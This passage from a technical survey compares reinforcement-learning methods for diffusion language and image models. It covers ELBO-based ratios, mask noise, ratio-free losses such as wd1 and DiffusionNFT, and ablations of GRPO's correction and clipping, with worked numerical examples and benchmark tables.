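The paper tested both choices on Sudoku by combining two probability estimates with two kinds of ratio. With d1's estimate, the model learned little using either token ratios or a whole-answer ratio. With the ELBO and token ratios, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The model learned quickly and kept its gains only with the ELBO and a whole-answer ratio. This is better evidence about estimators than any comparison of complete systems, although it covers a single task.

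Ou and colleagues also reran d1's method on two models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over answers of 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

| Task | LLaDA 8B | With d1's method | With ESPO | Dream 7B | With d1's method | With ESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.9 | 78.0 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Countdown | 18.7 | 33.9 | 81.0 | 11.2 | 30.8 | 66.8 |
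| Sudoku | 15.7 | 22.2 | 86.0 | 8.5 | 61.7 | 71.8 |

The gains are very large on Countdown and Sudoku but at most a few points on mathematics. Ou and colleagues attribute this difference to the nature of planning puzzles, where all parts of an answer have to fit together. That explanation is consistent with the weakness of independent scores, but the Dream results complicate it. With Dream, d1's method raised the Sudoku score from 8.5% to 61.7%. A crude estimate therefore doesn't rule out learning even when the parts of an answer are strongly correlated, and how much it hurts depends on the model.

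### When the bound moves and the probability doesn't

A ratio of two ELBOs compares two lower bounds, each with its own gap. If $\mathcal{D}_\theta(y)\ge0$ is the gap between the log-probability and the bound, then

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta-\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}=\big(\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{old}}\big)-\big(\mathcal{D}_\theta-\mathcal{D}_{\text{old}}\big).$$

The ratio is right only if the gap between the bound and the true log-probability stays the same. *DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this matters most for bad answers. A negative advantage makes the optimizer lower the bound, which can happen through a wider gap without the bad answer becoming any less likely.

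Suppose "A B" is a wrong answer, and an update raises its probability along the left-first order from 0.30 to 0.42 but lowers it along the right-first order from 0.18 to 0.08. The true probability rises from 0.24 to 0.25, while the bound falls from the equivalent of 0.232 to 0.183, a ratio of 0.79. With a clip width of 0.2 and no root, clipping would switch off the gradient as if the policy had already suppressed the answer enough. If the right-first probability fell to zero while the left-first probability stayed at 0.30, the ELBO would go to minus infinity, although the model would still write "A B" 15% of the time.

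The corresponding error for good answers is smaller. The bound can rise while the probability falls if the gap between them shrinks enough. For instance, setting both orders to 0.235 raises the bound and lowers the probability, both slightly. But this can't continue for long because the gap can't shrink below zero, whereas it can widen without limit.

SPG (Sandwiched Policy Gradient), a 2025 method, therefore uses the ELBO for answers with positive advantages and an upper bound for those with negative ones. The probability can't stay high once an upper bound on it is low, so the optimizer has to make the bad answer less likely. For example, the root mean square, which favors large values, of 0.30 and 0.18 is 0.247, just above the true probability of 0.24. If the probability under the right-first order drops to zero, the root mean square is still 0.212, and lowering it further requires lowering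 the probability under the left-first order too.

Multiplying an upper bound by a negative number gives a lower bound, so SPG's objective never exceeds the true one. But Jiang and colleagues point out that the upper bound for a diffusion model is intractable, and that SPG replaces it with an approximation that so far covers only certain settings. They also point out that a bound on the objective doesn't ensure that each step goes in the right direction, as the derivatives of 1.0 and 1.25 in the two-token example show.

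Their own method, DiPOD, is designed to keep the gap small instead. At each update, it adds a term that raises the ELBO of all the current rollouts, good and bad. On average, this doesn't reinforce mistakes, because the log-probability part of the extra gradient averages to zero, as a baseline's contribution does. Only the part that closes the gap remains. Jiang and colleagues report steadier training and higher rewards than earlier methods, both for language models and for simulated robots. However, the cancellation requires rollouts from the random-order distribution that the bound describes. A confidence-based sampler draws from a different distribution.

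### Noise in the exponent

The ELBO is an average over random masks, and a trainer can afford only a few of them. The resulting noise does more harm in a ratio than in a log-probability. Suppose the estimated log-ratio is correct on average but has a Gaussian error $e$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimated ratio is then too large by an average factor of

$$\mathbb{E}[\exp(e)]=\exp(\sigma^2/2).$$

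The inflation factor is 1.13 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 1.65 for $\sigma=1$. An error of +1 multiplies the ratio by 2.7, while an error of −1 divides it by 2.7. The increase is larger than the decrease, so errors in the two directions don't cancel on average.

If every answer had the same noise, the inflation would act like a larger step size. But the noise varies, so answers whose bound is hard to estimate get more weight than they should. The noise also interferes with clipping. With $\sigma=0.5$ and a band from 0.8 to 1.2, noise alone would push 36% of good answers above the band before the first update, and those answers would contribute nothing.

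The two-token example shows how large the noise from a single mask can be. If the random copy has both positions blank, the estimate of the log-probability is log 0.12 = −2.12. If only A is blank, the estimate is 2 log 0.9 = −0.21, and if only B is blank, it is 2 log 0.5 = −1.39. These values average to the ELBO, −1.46, with a standard deviation of 0.78. If the trainer draws separate masks for the current and old policies, the average ratio is 1.78 even when the two policies have identical weights.

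Taking the $N$-th root, as ESPO does, makes the inflation negligible for long answers. But it shrinks the real change in log-probability by the same factor, so it is no easier to tell which answers should be clipped.

The same problem affects the penalty for drifting from a reference model. If $d$ is the reference model's ELBO minus the current policy's, GRPO's usual penalty is $e^{d}-1-d$, which contains another exponential. Ou and colleagues found that the model barely learned Sudoku with this penalty, while $d^2/2$ worked well. The two penalties are nearly equal when $d$ is small. But if the two models are identical and $d$ has noise of standard deviation 3, the squared penalty averages 4.5 and the exponential one averages 89.

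### More masks, shared masks and fixed noise levels

The obvious remedy is to average over more masks. Four independent masks halve the standard deviation, which would reduce an inflation of 65% to 13%. Training time grows more slowly than the number of masks, because generation takes most of the time. Ou and colleagues trained on code for 100 steps, with 256 generation steps per answer and eight updates per batch, which took 5.6 hours with one mask, 6.8 with two and 9.1 with four. On Sudoku, the model learned clearly faster with two or four masks than with one, but on Countdown the difference was small. Their main experiments used two masks, in complementary pairs like those of Gong and colleagues.

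Scoring both policies on the same masked copies also reduces the noise and takes less computation. Ou and colleagues credit this method to the work on LLaDA 1.5, a version of LLaDA trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Before any update, shared masks make every ratio exactly 1, however noisy the two bounds are. After the update that raises the probability of B from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio for "A B" is 1.44 if only B is blank and 1.0 otherwise. The average is 1.11, and the standard deviation of the log-ratio is about 0.16, compared with about 1.1 for separate masks. Shared masks remove only the noise common to both policies, so they help most when the policies are close, as clipping is meant to keep them.

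The remaining noise comes from how many tokens the mask hides and which ones. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) removes the first source. Its method, GDPO, evaluates the bound at a few fixed masking rates and combines the results with fixed weights, as in numerical integration. It draws only the masked positions at random and uses the resulting ELBO in a ratio for the whole answer. In the paper's measurements, this gave lower bias and variance than drawing both the masking rate and the positions at random. For "A B", using one copy with one blank and one with two would reduce the standard deviation of the bound from 0.55 to 0.29, with the same two passes.

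*d-TreeRPO* (2025) correctly objects that reducing the variance does not shrink the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood. Even with unlimited masks, the ratio for "A B" would converge to 1.095 instead of the correct 1.125.

Other methods accept more bias in return for a stronger signal. *Consolidating Reinforcement Learning for Multimodal Discrete Diffusion Models* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaskGRPO, which shares masks between the policies but skips low masking rates. When most of the answer is visible, the network predicts the missing tokens with near certainty, and its predictions hardly change from one update to the next. For text, MaskGRPO masks at least 60% of the answer, and masks later tokens more often than early ones. The result is no longer an estimate of the ELBO, and raising the minimum to near 100% would bring back d1's fully masked answer. In the paper's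 tests on GSM8K, training was less stable when there was no minimum or when it was too high.

With answers of 256 tokens, MaskGRPO raised LLaDA from 76.7% to 84.2% on GSM8K, from 32.4% to 37.6% on MATH-500 and from 39.0% to 45.4% on MBPP. The corresponding figures for d1's method were 79.8%, 34.4% and 42.1%. Ma and colleagues changed several things at once, including the number of training steps, so we can't tell from these results how much the estimator contributed.

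*SLIM-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines shared masks, three fixed noise levels and whole-answer ratios. It computes and clips a separate ratio at each noise level, so the average over levels stays outside the exponent. The paper uses this method to train SDAR-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes in blocks of 16 tokens, and compares it with TraceRL, which scores recorded steps. On MATH-500, the original model scored 12.2%, ordinary random-mask training 12.8%, TraceRL 25.0% and SLIM-RL 31.4%. On GSM8K, the scores in the same order were 43.5%, 47.7%, 60.0% and 71.0%.

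Most of SLIM-RL's lead over TraceRL comes from its uneven masking rather than from estimating the output instead of scoring the path. SLIM-RL masks early blocks more heavily than late ones, and it also uses a more cautious sampler for its rollouts. When every block had the same masking rate, it scored 27.0% on MATH-500, against 26.1% for TraceRL with the same sampler at test time. With blocks of four tokens, where there are fewer steps of a recorded path to lose track of, the two methods were within half a point of each other on both benchmarks. It is safer to conclude that a low-noise estimate can match path scoring on such a model while training on less data. SLIM-RL reached TraceRL's best MATH-500 score with 46% as many training samples.

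### One ratio from many blocks

The largest reported use of such an estimate is in LLaDA2.1, with 16 and 100 billion parameters. Bie and colleagues use a clipped objective with one ratio per answer, which they assemble from its blocks:

$$\log\rho(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{n}w_n\sum_{b=1}^{B}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(y^b\mid z_n,x\big)-\log p_{\text{old}}\big(y^b\mid z_n,x\big)\Big].$$

Here $y^b$ is block $b$ of the finished answer, and $w_n$ is the weight of noise level $n$. The input $z_n$ is a masked copy of the answer followed by a clean copy. As in DiRL, the network scores each block using only the finished blocks before it, so one pass per noise level scores every block. Both policies get the same masked copy.

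This efficiency made reinforcement learning practical for long answers at that scale. The formula does not explicitly divide by the length of the answer, although the weights could include that division. Without it, an average increase of 0.001 in each token's log-probability would give a 4,000-token answer a ratio of about 55, far outside any usual clipping range.

The quality gain from this stage is unknown, because LLaDA2.1 also learned to edit and Bie and colleagues give no results for the same model without reinforcement learning. In its higher-quality mode, the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 averaged 73.5% over a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 72.4% for LLaDA2.0. The smaller model averaged 63.9%, up from 63.4%.

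The ratio also leaves out the model's distinguishing feature, its ability to overwrite its own tokens. It measures how well the network restores the finished text from a masked copy, which doesn't contain the tokens that the sampler overwrote. A good grade therefore gives no direct credit to the draft or to the decision to change it. The ratio also omits the probability that the editor would leave the finished tokens unchanged.

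Bie and colleagues say their training software supports both filling and editing when it estimates likelihoods. But their published ratio has no term for an edit, and they list integrating editing into reinforcement learning as future work.

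## The case for updates without a probability ratio

Scoring the path and estimating the output's probability both supply the ratio. A third option is to use a loss that doesn't contain one. The case for this is strongest when the probability is hardest to estimate, because a ratio exponentiates errors in the log-probabilities, while a loss that uses only the current log-probability doesn't.

### Keeping the good samples

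The simplest such method is rejection sampling, which discards the bad outputs and fine-tunes the model on the rest. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) repeats this process. In each round, the model generates several outputs for each prompt, a reward model selects the best one, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the selected outputs. The trainer needs only finished outputs, so the same method works for language models and image diffusion models.

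For rewards of 0 and 1, the rejection sampling loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answers. On fresh samples, its gradient is that of REINFORCE without a baseline, because a reward of 0 removes the wrong answers from the sum. The methods differ from the second update on the same batch, when the policy gradient needs a probability ratio, while rejection sampling keeps raising the probability of the old policy's correct answers without one.

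*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested this on autoregressive models, which provide the exact ratio. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks before training, 52.3% after RAFT, 52.5% after PPO and 56.3% after GRPO. Adding the token ratio and clipping to RAFT raised its score to 56.1%, but adding the ratio without clipping made RAFT worse. So when the exact ratio is easy to compute, it is useful mainly because it allows clipping.

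Training only on successes also quickly reduces the variety of the model's answers. In the same experiments, RAFT learned faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO later overtook it.

### From a target distribution to a weighted loss

Tang, Dolga and colleagues (2025), in *wd1*, designed a loss without a ratio for diffusion language models. They start from the policy they would like to reach, which earns a high advantage $A$ without moving far from the old policy:

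$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[A(x,y)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{old}})$ over the new policy's outputs, and $\lambda$ sets the price of moving. The solution is the old policy with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its advantage:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{A(x,y)/\lambda},$$

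where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the old policy gives a correct answer probability 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, their advantages are 0.8 and −0.2. With $\lambda=1$, the target gives the correct answer probability 0.40.

The next step is to fit the model to this target by minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$. Apart from a constant, this equals

$$-\sum_y\pi^*(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=-\frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[e^{A(x,y)/\lambda}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

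The old policy's probability no longer needs to be computed, because its rollouts already occur with that frequency. $Z$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it affects only the scale. The full method can also penalize distance from a reference model, but the experiments omit this penalty, so only the current policy's log-probability remains. LUFFY instead sets the denominator to 1, which leaves the current probability as a weight on the gradient.

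This loss raises the log-probability of every sampled answer, including the wrong ones. In a group of six answers with one correct, the correct answer gets 35% of the total weight and the five wrong answers share 65%. Tang and colleagues therefore subtract a second set of weights that favors bad answers:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{wd1}}=-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(w_i^+-w_i^-)\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),\qquad w_i^{\pm}=\frac{e^{\pm A_i}}{\sum_j e^{\pm A_j}}.$$

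The correct answer in the group of six now has a weight of 0.28, and each wrong answer has a weight of −0.057. Without the second set of weights, training reduced LLaDA's accuracy from 19.5% to 13.7% on Countdown and from 76.7% to 65.7% on GSM8K.

Tang and colleagues credit the exponential weights for the speed of their method's extended version. But 0.28 and −0.057 are in the same proportion as the ordinary group advantages, 0.83 and −0.17. The proportions match in every group when rewards are 0 or 1 and the weights are normalized within the group, so the exponential changes only the size of the step.

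### How much dropping the ratio gained

Tang and colleagues illustrated the problem with ratios by plotting them for an example from GSM8K after one policy update, with a clipping band from 0.5 to 1.5. The ratios computed from the ELBO scattered widely, some of them outside the band, and those from d1's one-pass estimate could differ substantially from the ELBO ratios. The plot has no exact ratio for comparison, so it doesn't show how large the errors were.

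The performance comparison is more useful because wd1 estimates the log-probability the same way d1 does. The table gives LLaDA's percentage accuracy with 256-token answers.

| Task | Before training | d1's ratio method | The same after supervised training | wd1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 6.7 | 16.1 | 17.6 | 76.4 |
| Countdown | 19.5 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 51.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.7 | 80.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
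| MATH-500 | 32.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The scores differ greatly on the puzzles but hardly at all on mathematics. Most of wd1's Sudoku gain came late, with its score rising from 25.2% after 5,000 steps to 76.4% after 12,500. Besides the ratio, the runs also differed in their penalties, since d1's method kept an exponential penalty for drifting from a reference model and wd1 had none. Ou and colleagues found that such a penalty could by itself stop a model from learning Sudoku. Their method, ESPO, kept a ratio but based it on a better probability estimate, and it scored higher than wd1 on both puzzles. A method that uses a ratio can therefore learn these puzzles if its estimate is good enough.

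Dropping the old and reference probabilities also saved time. With eight updates per batch, it cut the forward passes needed for probabilities from ten to eight and the time per batch from 103.5 to 81.2 seconds.

The extended version, wd1++, also uses the complete answers that LLaDA predicts at each intermediate step. It grades each answer and scores it given the partly filled text at that step. With all the model's weights trained, it reached 84.5% on GSM8K and 44.2% on MATH-500 after 20 training steps and 1,280 rollouts. MDPO, another method for diffusion models, reached 83.4% and 43.4% with 19,200 rollouts. Each wd1++ rollout supplies many graded answers, so the reduction in graded answers is smaller than the difference in rollouts suggests. Plain wd1 with all weights trained scored 43.6% on MATH-500, so the intermediate answers added little there.

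### Contrasting good and bad images

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids even the log-probability. It trains an image model through its original flow-matching loss, $\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t)-v\rVert^2$, where $x_t$ is a noisy copy of a finished image and $v$ is the correct velocity, the direction from the image to the noise.

DiffusionNFT converts each image's reward into a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image for its prompt. It treats $r$ as the probability that the image is good. It then combines the old and current velocities in two ways:

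$$v_\theta^+=(1-\beta)v_{\text{old}}+\beta v_\theta,\qquad v_\theta^-=(1+\beta)v_{\text{old}}-\beta v_\theta,$$

and minimizes

$$r\,\lVert v_\theta^+-v\rVert^2+(1-r)\,\lVert v_\theta^--v\rVert^2.$$

With $\beta=1$, $v_\theta^+$ is the current velocity and $v_\theta^-$ is its reflection across the old velocity. Training fits the network to good images in the usual way and fits the reflection to bad images, which moves the network in the opposite direction.

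Suppose a fifth of the images behind a noisy point are good and need a velocity of 8, while the rest are bad and need −2. The old model predicts the average, 0. The loss is then $0.2(v_\theta-8)^2+0.8(-v_\theta+2)^2$, which is lowest when $v_\theta=3.2$. Rejection sampling would aim for 8. In general, the new velocity is the old one plus $2/\beta$ times the share of good images times the distance from the old velocity to the good one.

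The trainer needs only the finished images and their rewards, whereas Flow-GRPO has to add noise at every step and store the path. Because the trainer doesn't need the noise, it can use images from noiseless samplers, which gave better results in Zheng and colleagues' tests than images from noisy ones.

In direct comparisons on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO. It raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO went from 0.63 to 0.95 in over 5,000. DiffusionNFT started lower because, unlike Flow-GRPO, it didn't use classifier-free guidance, a common technique that combines predictions made with and without the prompt. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path.

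The bad images are essential. When Zheng and colleagues removed the term for these images, rewards collapsed almost at once. They note that for language models, by contrast, rejection sampling remains a strong baseline.

### Velocity alignment for text

*Efficient Token-Level Policy Optimization for Masked Diffusion Models via Velocity Alignment* (Kang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to masked diffusion language models in a method called LFPO. It represents each possible token as a corner of a geometric figure and the network's prediction as a point inside it. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the network's raw scores is the prediction minus the correct corner. This difference corresponds to the velocity error in an image model.

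For each blank in a recorded, partly filled text, LFPO takes the change in log-probabilities from a reference model, $\Delta=\log\pi_\theta-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and defines two targets:

$$\log\pi^{\pm}=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}\pm\beta\Delta.$$

The loss is $r\cdot\mathrm{CE}(\pi^+,\pi_\theta)+(1-r)\cdot\mathrm{CE}(\pi^-,\pi_\theta)$, where CE is the cross-entropy, $r$ is the reward of the whole answer, and the software treats the targets $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ as constants. The loss is meant to strengthen the change from the reference when an answer succeeds and reverse it when an answer fails.

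As published, this loss can't do that. The default $\beta=1$ makes $\pi^+$ identical to the current policy. The cross-entropy between a policy and a frozen copy of itself has zero gradient, so successful answers contribute nothing to the update. At the start of training, the current and reference models are the same, so both targets equal the current policy and the whole gradient is zero whatever the rewards. Yet the positive term alone reportedly raised the reasoning average by 7.4 points. The software presumably uses a different loss, such as one that compares the two implied policies with the tokens of the finished answer, as DiffusionNFT compares its two velocities with the finished image.

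The results are therefore evidence for the system Kang and colleagues ran, but not for the formula. The system's strongest competitor was AGRPO, a 2025 method that estimates the policy gradient from sampled generation steps.

| | Before training | AGRPO | LFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on code (%) | 55.1 | 60.6 | 60.8 |
| Average on reasoning (%) | 57.2 | 66.6 | 67.1 |
| Average generation steps, code | 332 | 336 | 291 |
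| Average generation steps, reasoning | 1,202 | 1,226 | 1,043 |

The accuracy differences are too small to show which method is better, since both 95% confidence intervals include zero. Kang and colleagues instead emphasize LFPO's stability. Its standard deviation between seeds is 0.2 to 0.3 points, compared with about 1 for AGRPO. But they report the same GSM8K score of 79.6% with a spread of 0.3 in their main results and 1.2 in an ablation, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

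The difference in training time is clearer. A GSM8K run on eight H20 GPUs took about 42 hours with LFPO and 152 with AGRPO. LFPO scores only eight recorded steps per rollout, one from each eighth of the path. A method with a ratio could save time in the same way, as Kunde and colleagues did by scoring only the eight most uncertain steps.

### What remains of the likelihood

Descriptions of these methods as "likelihood-free" can mislead. Most of them still need a probability, or a close substitute, from the current model.

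| Method | Needed from the current model | Needed from the old or reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT | Log-probability or training loss of good outputs | Samples |
| wd1 | Estimated log-probability of all outputs | Samples |
| LFPO | Token probabilities at recorded steps | Samples and token probabilities at the same steps |
| DiffusionNFT | Velocities at noisy copies | Samples and velocities at the same copies |

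Tang and colleagues prove that an error in the log-probability affects wd1's loss linearly but can affect GRPO's exponentially. This is an advantage, but the proof covers the value of the loss, and training uses its gradient. The log-probability estimate that wd1 takes from d1 does not account for how tokens depend on one another, so its gradient is also wrong, and removing the ratio does not correct this error. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is biased.

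An ELBO would be a better estimate, but Jiang and colleagues found that for bad answers, the bound falls while the probability doesn't. This weakness affects a weighted log-likelihood as well as a ratio.

DiffusionNFT comes closest to avoiding likelihoods, since it never assigns a probability to an image. But its squared error is still closely related to that probability, because the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, with suitable weights for the noise levels, bounds the image's negative log-probability.

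### When the samples come from elsewhere

Without a ratio, an update no longer corrects for the difference between the sampler and the current policy. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* offers a reason why this might be acceptable. It derives the update

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward, without assuming that the policy wrote the answers.

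The derivation starts from the same kind of target as wd1, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\text{now}}\,e^{R/\tau}$, where $\pi_{\text{now}}$ is the policy before the update and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Taking logarithms and comparing two answers removes the unknown constant $Z$. At the target, any two answers must satisfy

$$R_1-\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_1)}=R_2-\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_2)}.$$

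This equation holds for any pair, regardless of what generated the samples. A natural loss replaces $\pi^*$ with the model and sums the squared difference between the two sides over all pairs in the group. Before the first step, the model equals $\pi_{\text{now}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the gradient is proportional to the update above.

The derivation explains why the update can be reasonable with borrowed or outdated samples, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy improves. The paper gives a counterexample with three answers whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1. A fixed sampler produces them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the average reward is 0.58. The update pushes each answer's raw score by its frequency times its advantage, which gives −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The second-best answer gets about three times the push of the best one, and the policy converges to it.

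An importance ratio would correct this. If the current policy gives each answer probability 1/3, the ratio is 3.3 for the best answer and 0.56 for the second-best. With the policy's own average reward of 0.6 as the baseline, the pushes become 0.133 and 0.067, so the best answer gains most. Drawing fresh samples often also reduces the problem, because the sampler then stays close to the current policy, but this isn't possible with a fixed set of samples.

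### Limiting the step without clipping

Without a ratio there is nothing to clip, so these methods need another way to stop the policy from moving too far on one batch. wd1's derivation includes a limit, but its final loss does not preserve it. In the example with answer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the positive weights alone would stop the correct answer's probability at the target of 0.40. With the negative weights included, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. In practice, a small learning rate, a cap on the size of each gradient, and fresh rollouts after 12 updates keep the policy from moving too far.

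DiffusionNFT's loss does have a minimum, because both of its terms are squared errors. The method also updates its sampler gradually, by averaging the sampler's weights with the current ones:

$$\theta_{\text{old}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{old}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

When the new weights were copied outright ($\eta=0$), training progressed quickly at first and then became unstable. With $\eta=0.9$, learning was slow. Zheng and colleagues start with a small $\eta$ and increase it during training.

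LFPO uses the same kind of averaging for its reference model, and its results depend heavily on how that model is updated. On HumanEval, the model scored 72.0% before training and 75.6% after training with a gradually increasing $\eta$. A constant $\eta$ of 0.9 gave 70.8%, and periodically replacing the reference with the current model gave 60.1%.

The off-policy derivation of group-relative REINFORCE suggests adding a penalty, and the same paper reinterprets two existing methods in this way. One, from Moonshot AI's Kimi team, adds the squared difference between the current and old log-probabilities. This penalty requires the old log-probability again, but does not exponentiate it.

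The other, Meta's AsymRE, needs no old probability. It lowers the baseline from $\bar R$ to $\bar R-\delta$, which raises the weight of every sampled answer, good or bad. How well this limits the step depends on $\delta$. In the two-answer example, $\delta=0.5$ gives both answers positive weights, and repeated training on the same data stops changing the policy when the correct answer's probability reaches 0.52. With $\delta=0.1$, the wrong answer still has a negative weight, so the loss again has no minimum.

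## Which choices matter in direct comparisons

Training without a probability ratio often works if something else limits the size of each policy update, which suggests that GRPO's clipping may matter more than its correction for samples from an older policy. Comparing complete systems can't show whether this is true, because they usually also differ in model, data and sampler. Several studies have instead changed one part of the method at a time.

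### Removing the correction or the clip

Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio's two uses in GRPO, correction and clipping, by removing one at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown for 300 steps, with eight answers per prompt and two updates per batch. Replacing the correction $\rho_t$ with 1 while keeping the clip barely affected stability and slowed learning only slightly. Removing the clip while keeping the correction made training unstable. Removing the correction was also harmless in GSPO and in DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different upper and lower clip limits.

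In the earlier three-token answer, the ratios are 1.1, 1.5 and 1.0, and GRPO weights the three gradients by 1.1, 0 and 1.0. Removing the correction changes the weights to 1, 0 and 1. Removing the clip changes them to 1.1, 1.5 and 1.0, so the update keeps raising the second token's probability even though it has already passed the clipping limit.

This experiment covers a very small gap between the sampler and the policy. At the first of the two updates, the samples are fresh, so every ratio is 1 and the correction does nothing. At the second, the policy is one step away from the sampler. The clip's large effect after one step is more surprising. Large weights can't be the whole reason, because runs with neither the clip nor the correction also became unstable.

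Not every method needs a clip. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, ended with a reward of 0.74 with both the correction and the clip, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang and colleagues attribute this stability to smaller updates. With one correct answer out of eight, the division raises that answer's advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. But they note elsewhere that their optimizer largely cancels a uniform change of scale. The division may therefore matter because it shifts weight toward prompts where nearly all answers got the same reward.

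With one update per batch, where the clip never takes effect, GRPO improved at first, then collapsed within 800 steps. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model (coefficient 0.001) didn't help, and the reward in that run fell to zero around step 900. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training needs a limit that still works when the samples are fresh.

Engine mismatch may also have caused the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw, since they used a standard setup with separate engines. In the VeXact experiments, mismatch was enough to ruin training even on fresh samples. The collapse therefore doesn't prove that a missing limit can ruin training by itself.

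### A limit that uses only the current probability

Zhang and colleagues replace the clip with a test that needs no old probability. Their method, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), computes the average log-probability of an answer's tokens under the current policy,

$$\bar\ell_\theta(x,y)=\frac1{|y|}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

and drops the answer from the update if this exceeds −0.15. That threshold corresponds to a geometric mean of 0.86 per token, so an answer whose tokens typically have probability 0.9 is out and one at 0.8 stays in. The remaining answers get the plain policy gradient, without a ratio.

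The theoretical motivation is that small changes to extreme probabilities alter a distribution a great deal. If an update changes the probability $p$ of one outcome by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is at least about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

For the same probability change $\delta$, the divergence is 25 times larger at $p=0.99$ than at $p=0.5$. But training changes a token's probability only through its raw score. A small change $\Delta$ in the score changes the probability by only $p(1-p)\Delta$, which gives a divergence of $p(1-p)\Delta^2/2$. This is largest at $p=0.5$, the opposite of what LGPO needs. Zhang and colleagues reply that the optimizer rescales small gradients, so high-probability tokens can still change. This is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem.

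The ablations are better evidence. Training collapsed within 100 steps when the same share of answers was dropped at random. It also collapsed when the gate removed only confident answers with positive advantages, and when the gate was applied only some of the time.

LGPO's gate removed 24.7% of training tokens on Countdown, compared with 1.6% for GSPO's clip. Nearly half of the removed tokens had zero advantage and would have contributed nothing. Another 45% came from answers with negative advantages, and only 6% from answers with positive ones. LGPO therefore works mainly by not penalizing high-confidence answers that scored badly. Because it never compares the policy with an earlier version, it filters answers more than it limits how far the policy moves.

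LGPO showed no measurable loss of accuracy compared with GRPO. Across four mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 26.0% with LGPO and 25.5% with GRPO, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 34.0% with LGPO and 33.0% with GRPO. The smaller model's gain comes mostly from AIME 2024, where it scored 17.9% with LGPO and 12.1% with GRPO, a difference of fewer than two problems out of 30. On the much larger OlympiadBench, it scored lower with LGPO (35.0%) than with GRPO (38.2%).

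Training time falls by about 15% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. They report a saving of about 18%, but that figure is the increase in speed. Their baseline recomputes old probabilities in the training engine, so a system that already reuses the recorded probabilities would save less.

A diffusion model could use LGPO only with an estimate of the current probability, such as the ELBO. The ELBO is a lower bound, so a gate based on it would keep some answers that the exact gate would drop.

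### Why the correction matters little for small gaps

Pang, Luo and Jin (2026), in *TIC-GRPO*, removed importance sampling when training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They made several updates with gradients estimated at the old policy before collecting new samples. The reward didn't drop noticeably, and late in training it was slightly higher than GRPO's.

In plain gradient ascent, several steps with gradients from the same old weights add up to one larger step. The ablation therefore suggests that the policy moves too little within a batch to matter. Pang and colleagues give the same reason, noting that GRPO typically refreshes the old policy every 4 to 10 steps. The ablation also left no ratio to clip. Their formulation of GRPO, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which may be why training stayed stable.

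They nevertheless propose a more exact correction, which uses the ratio for the whole answer without GSPO's root and caps it from above. They report that it beats GRPO, but the proposal also changes the clipping and the length normalization, so its results don't contradict the ablation.

The error from leaving out the correction is, for one token,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(1-\rho_t)\,A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big].$$

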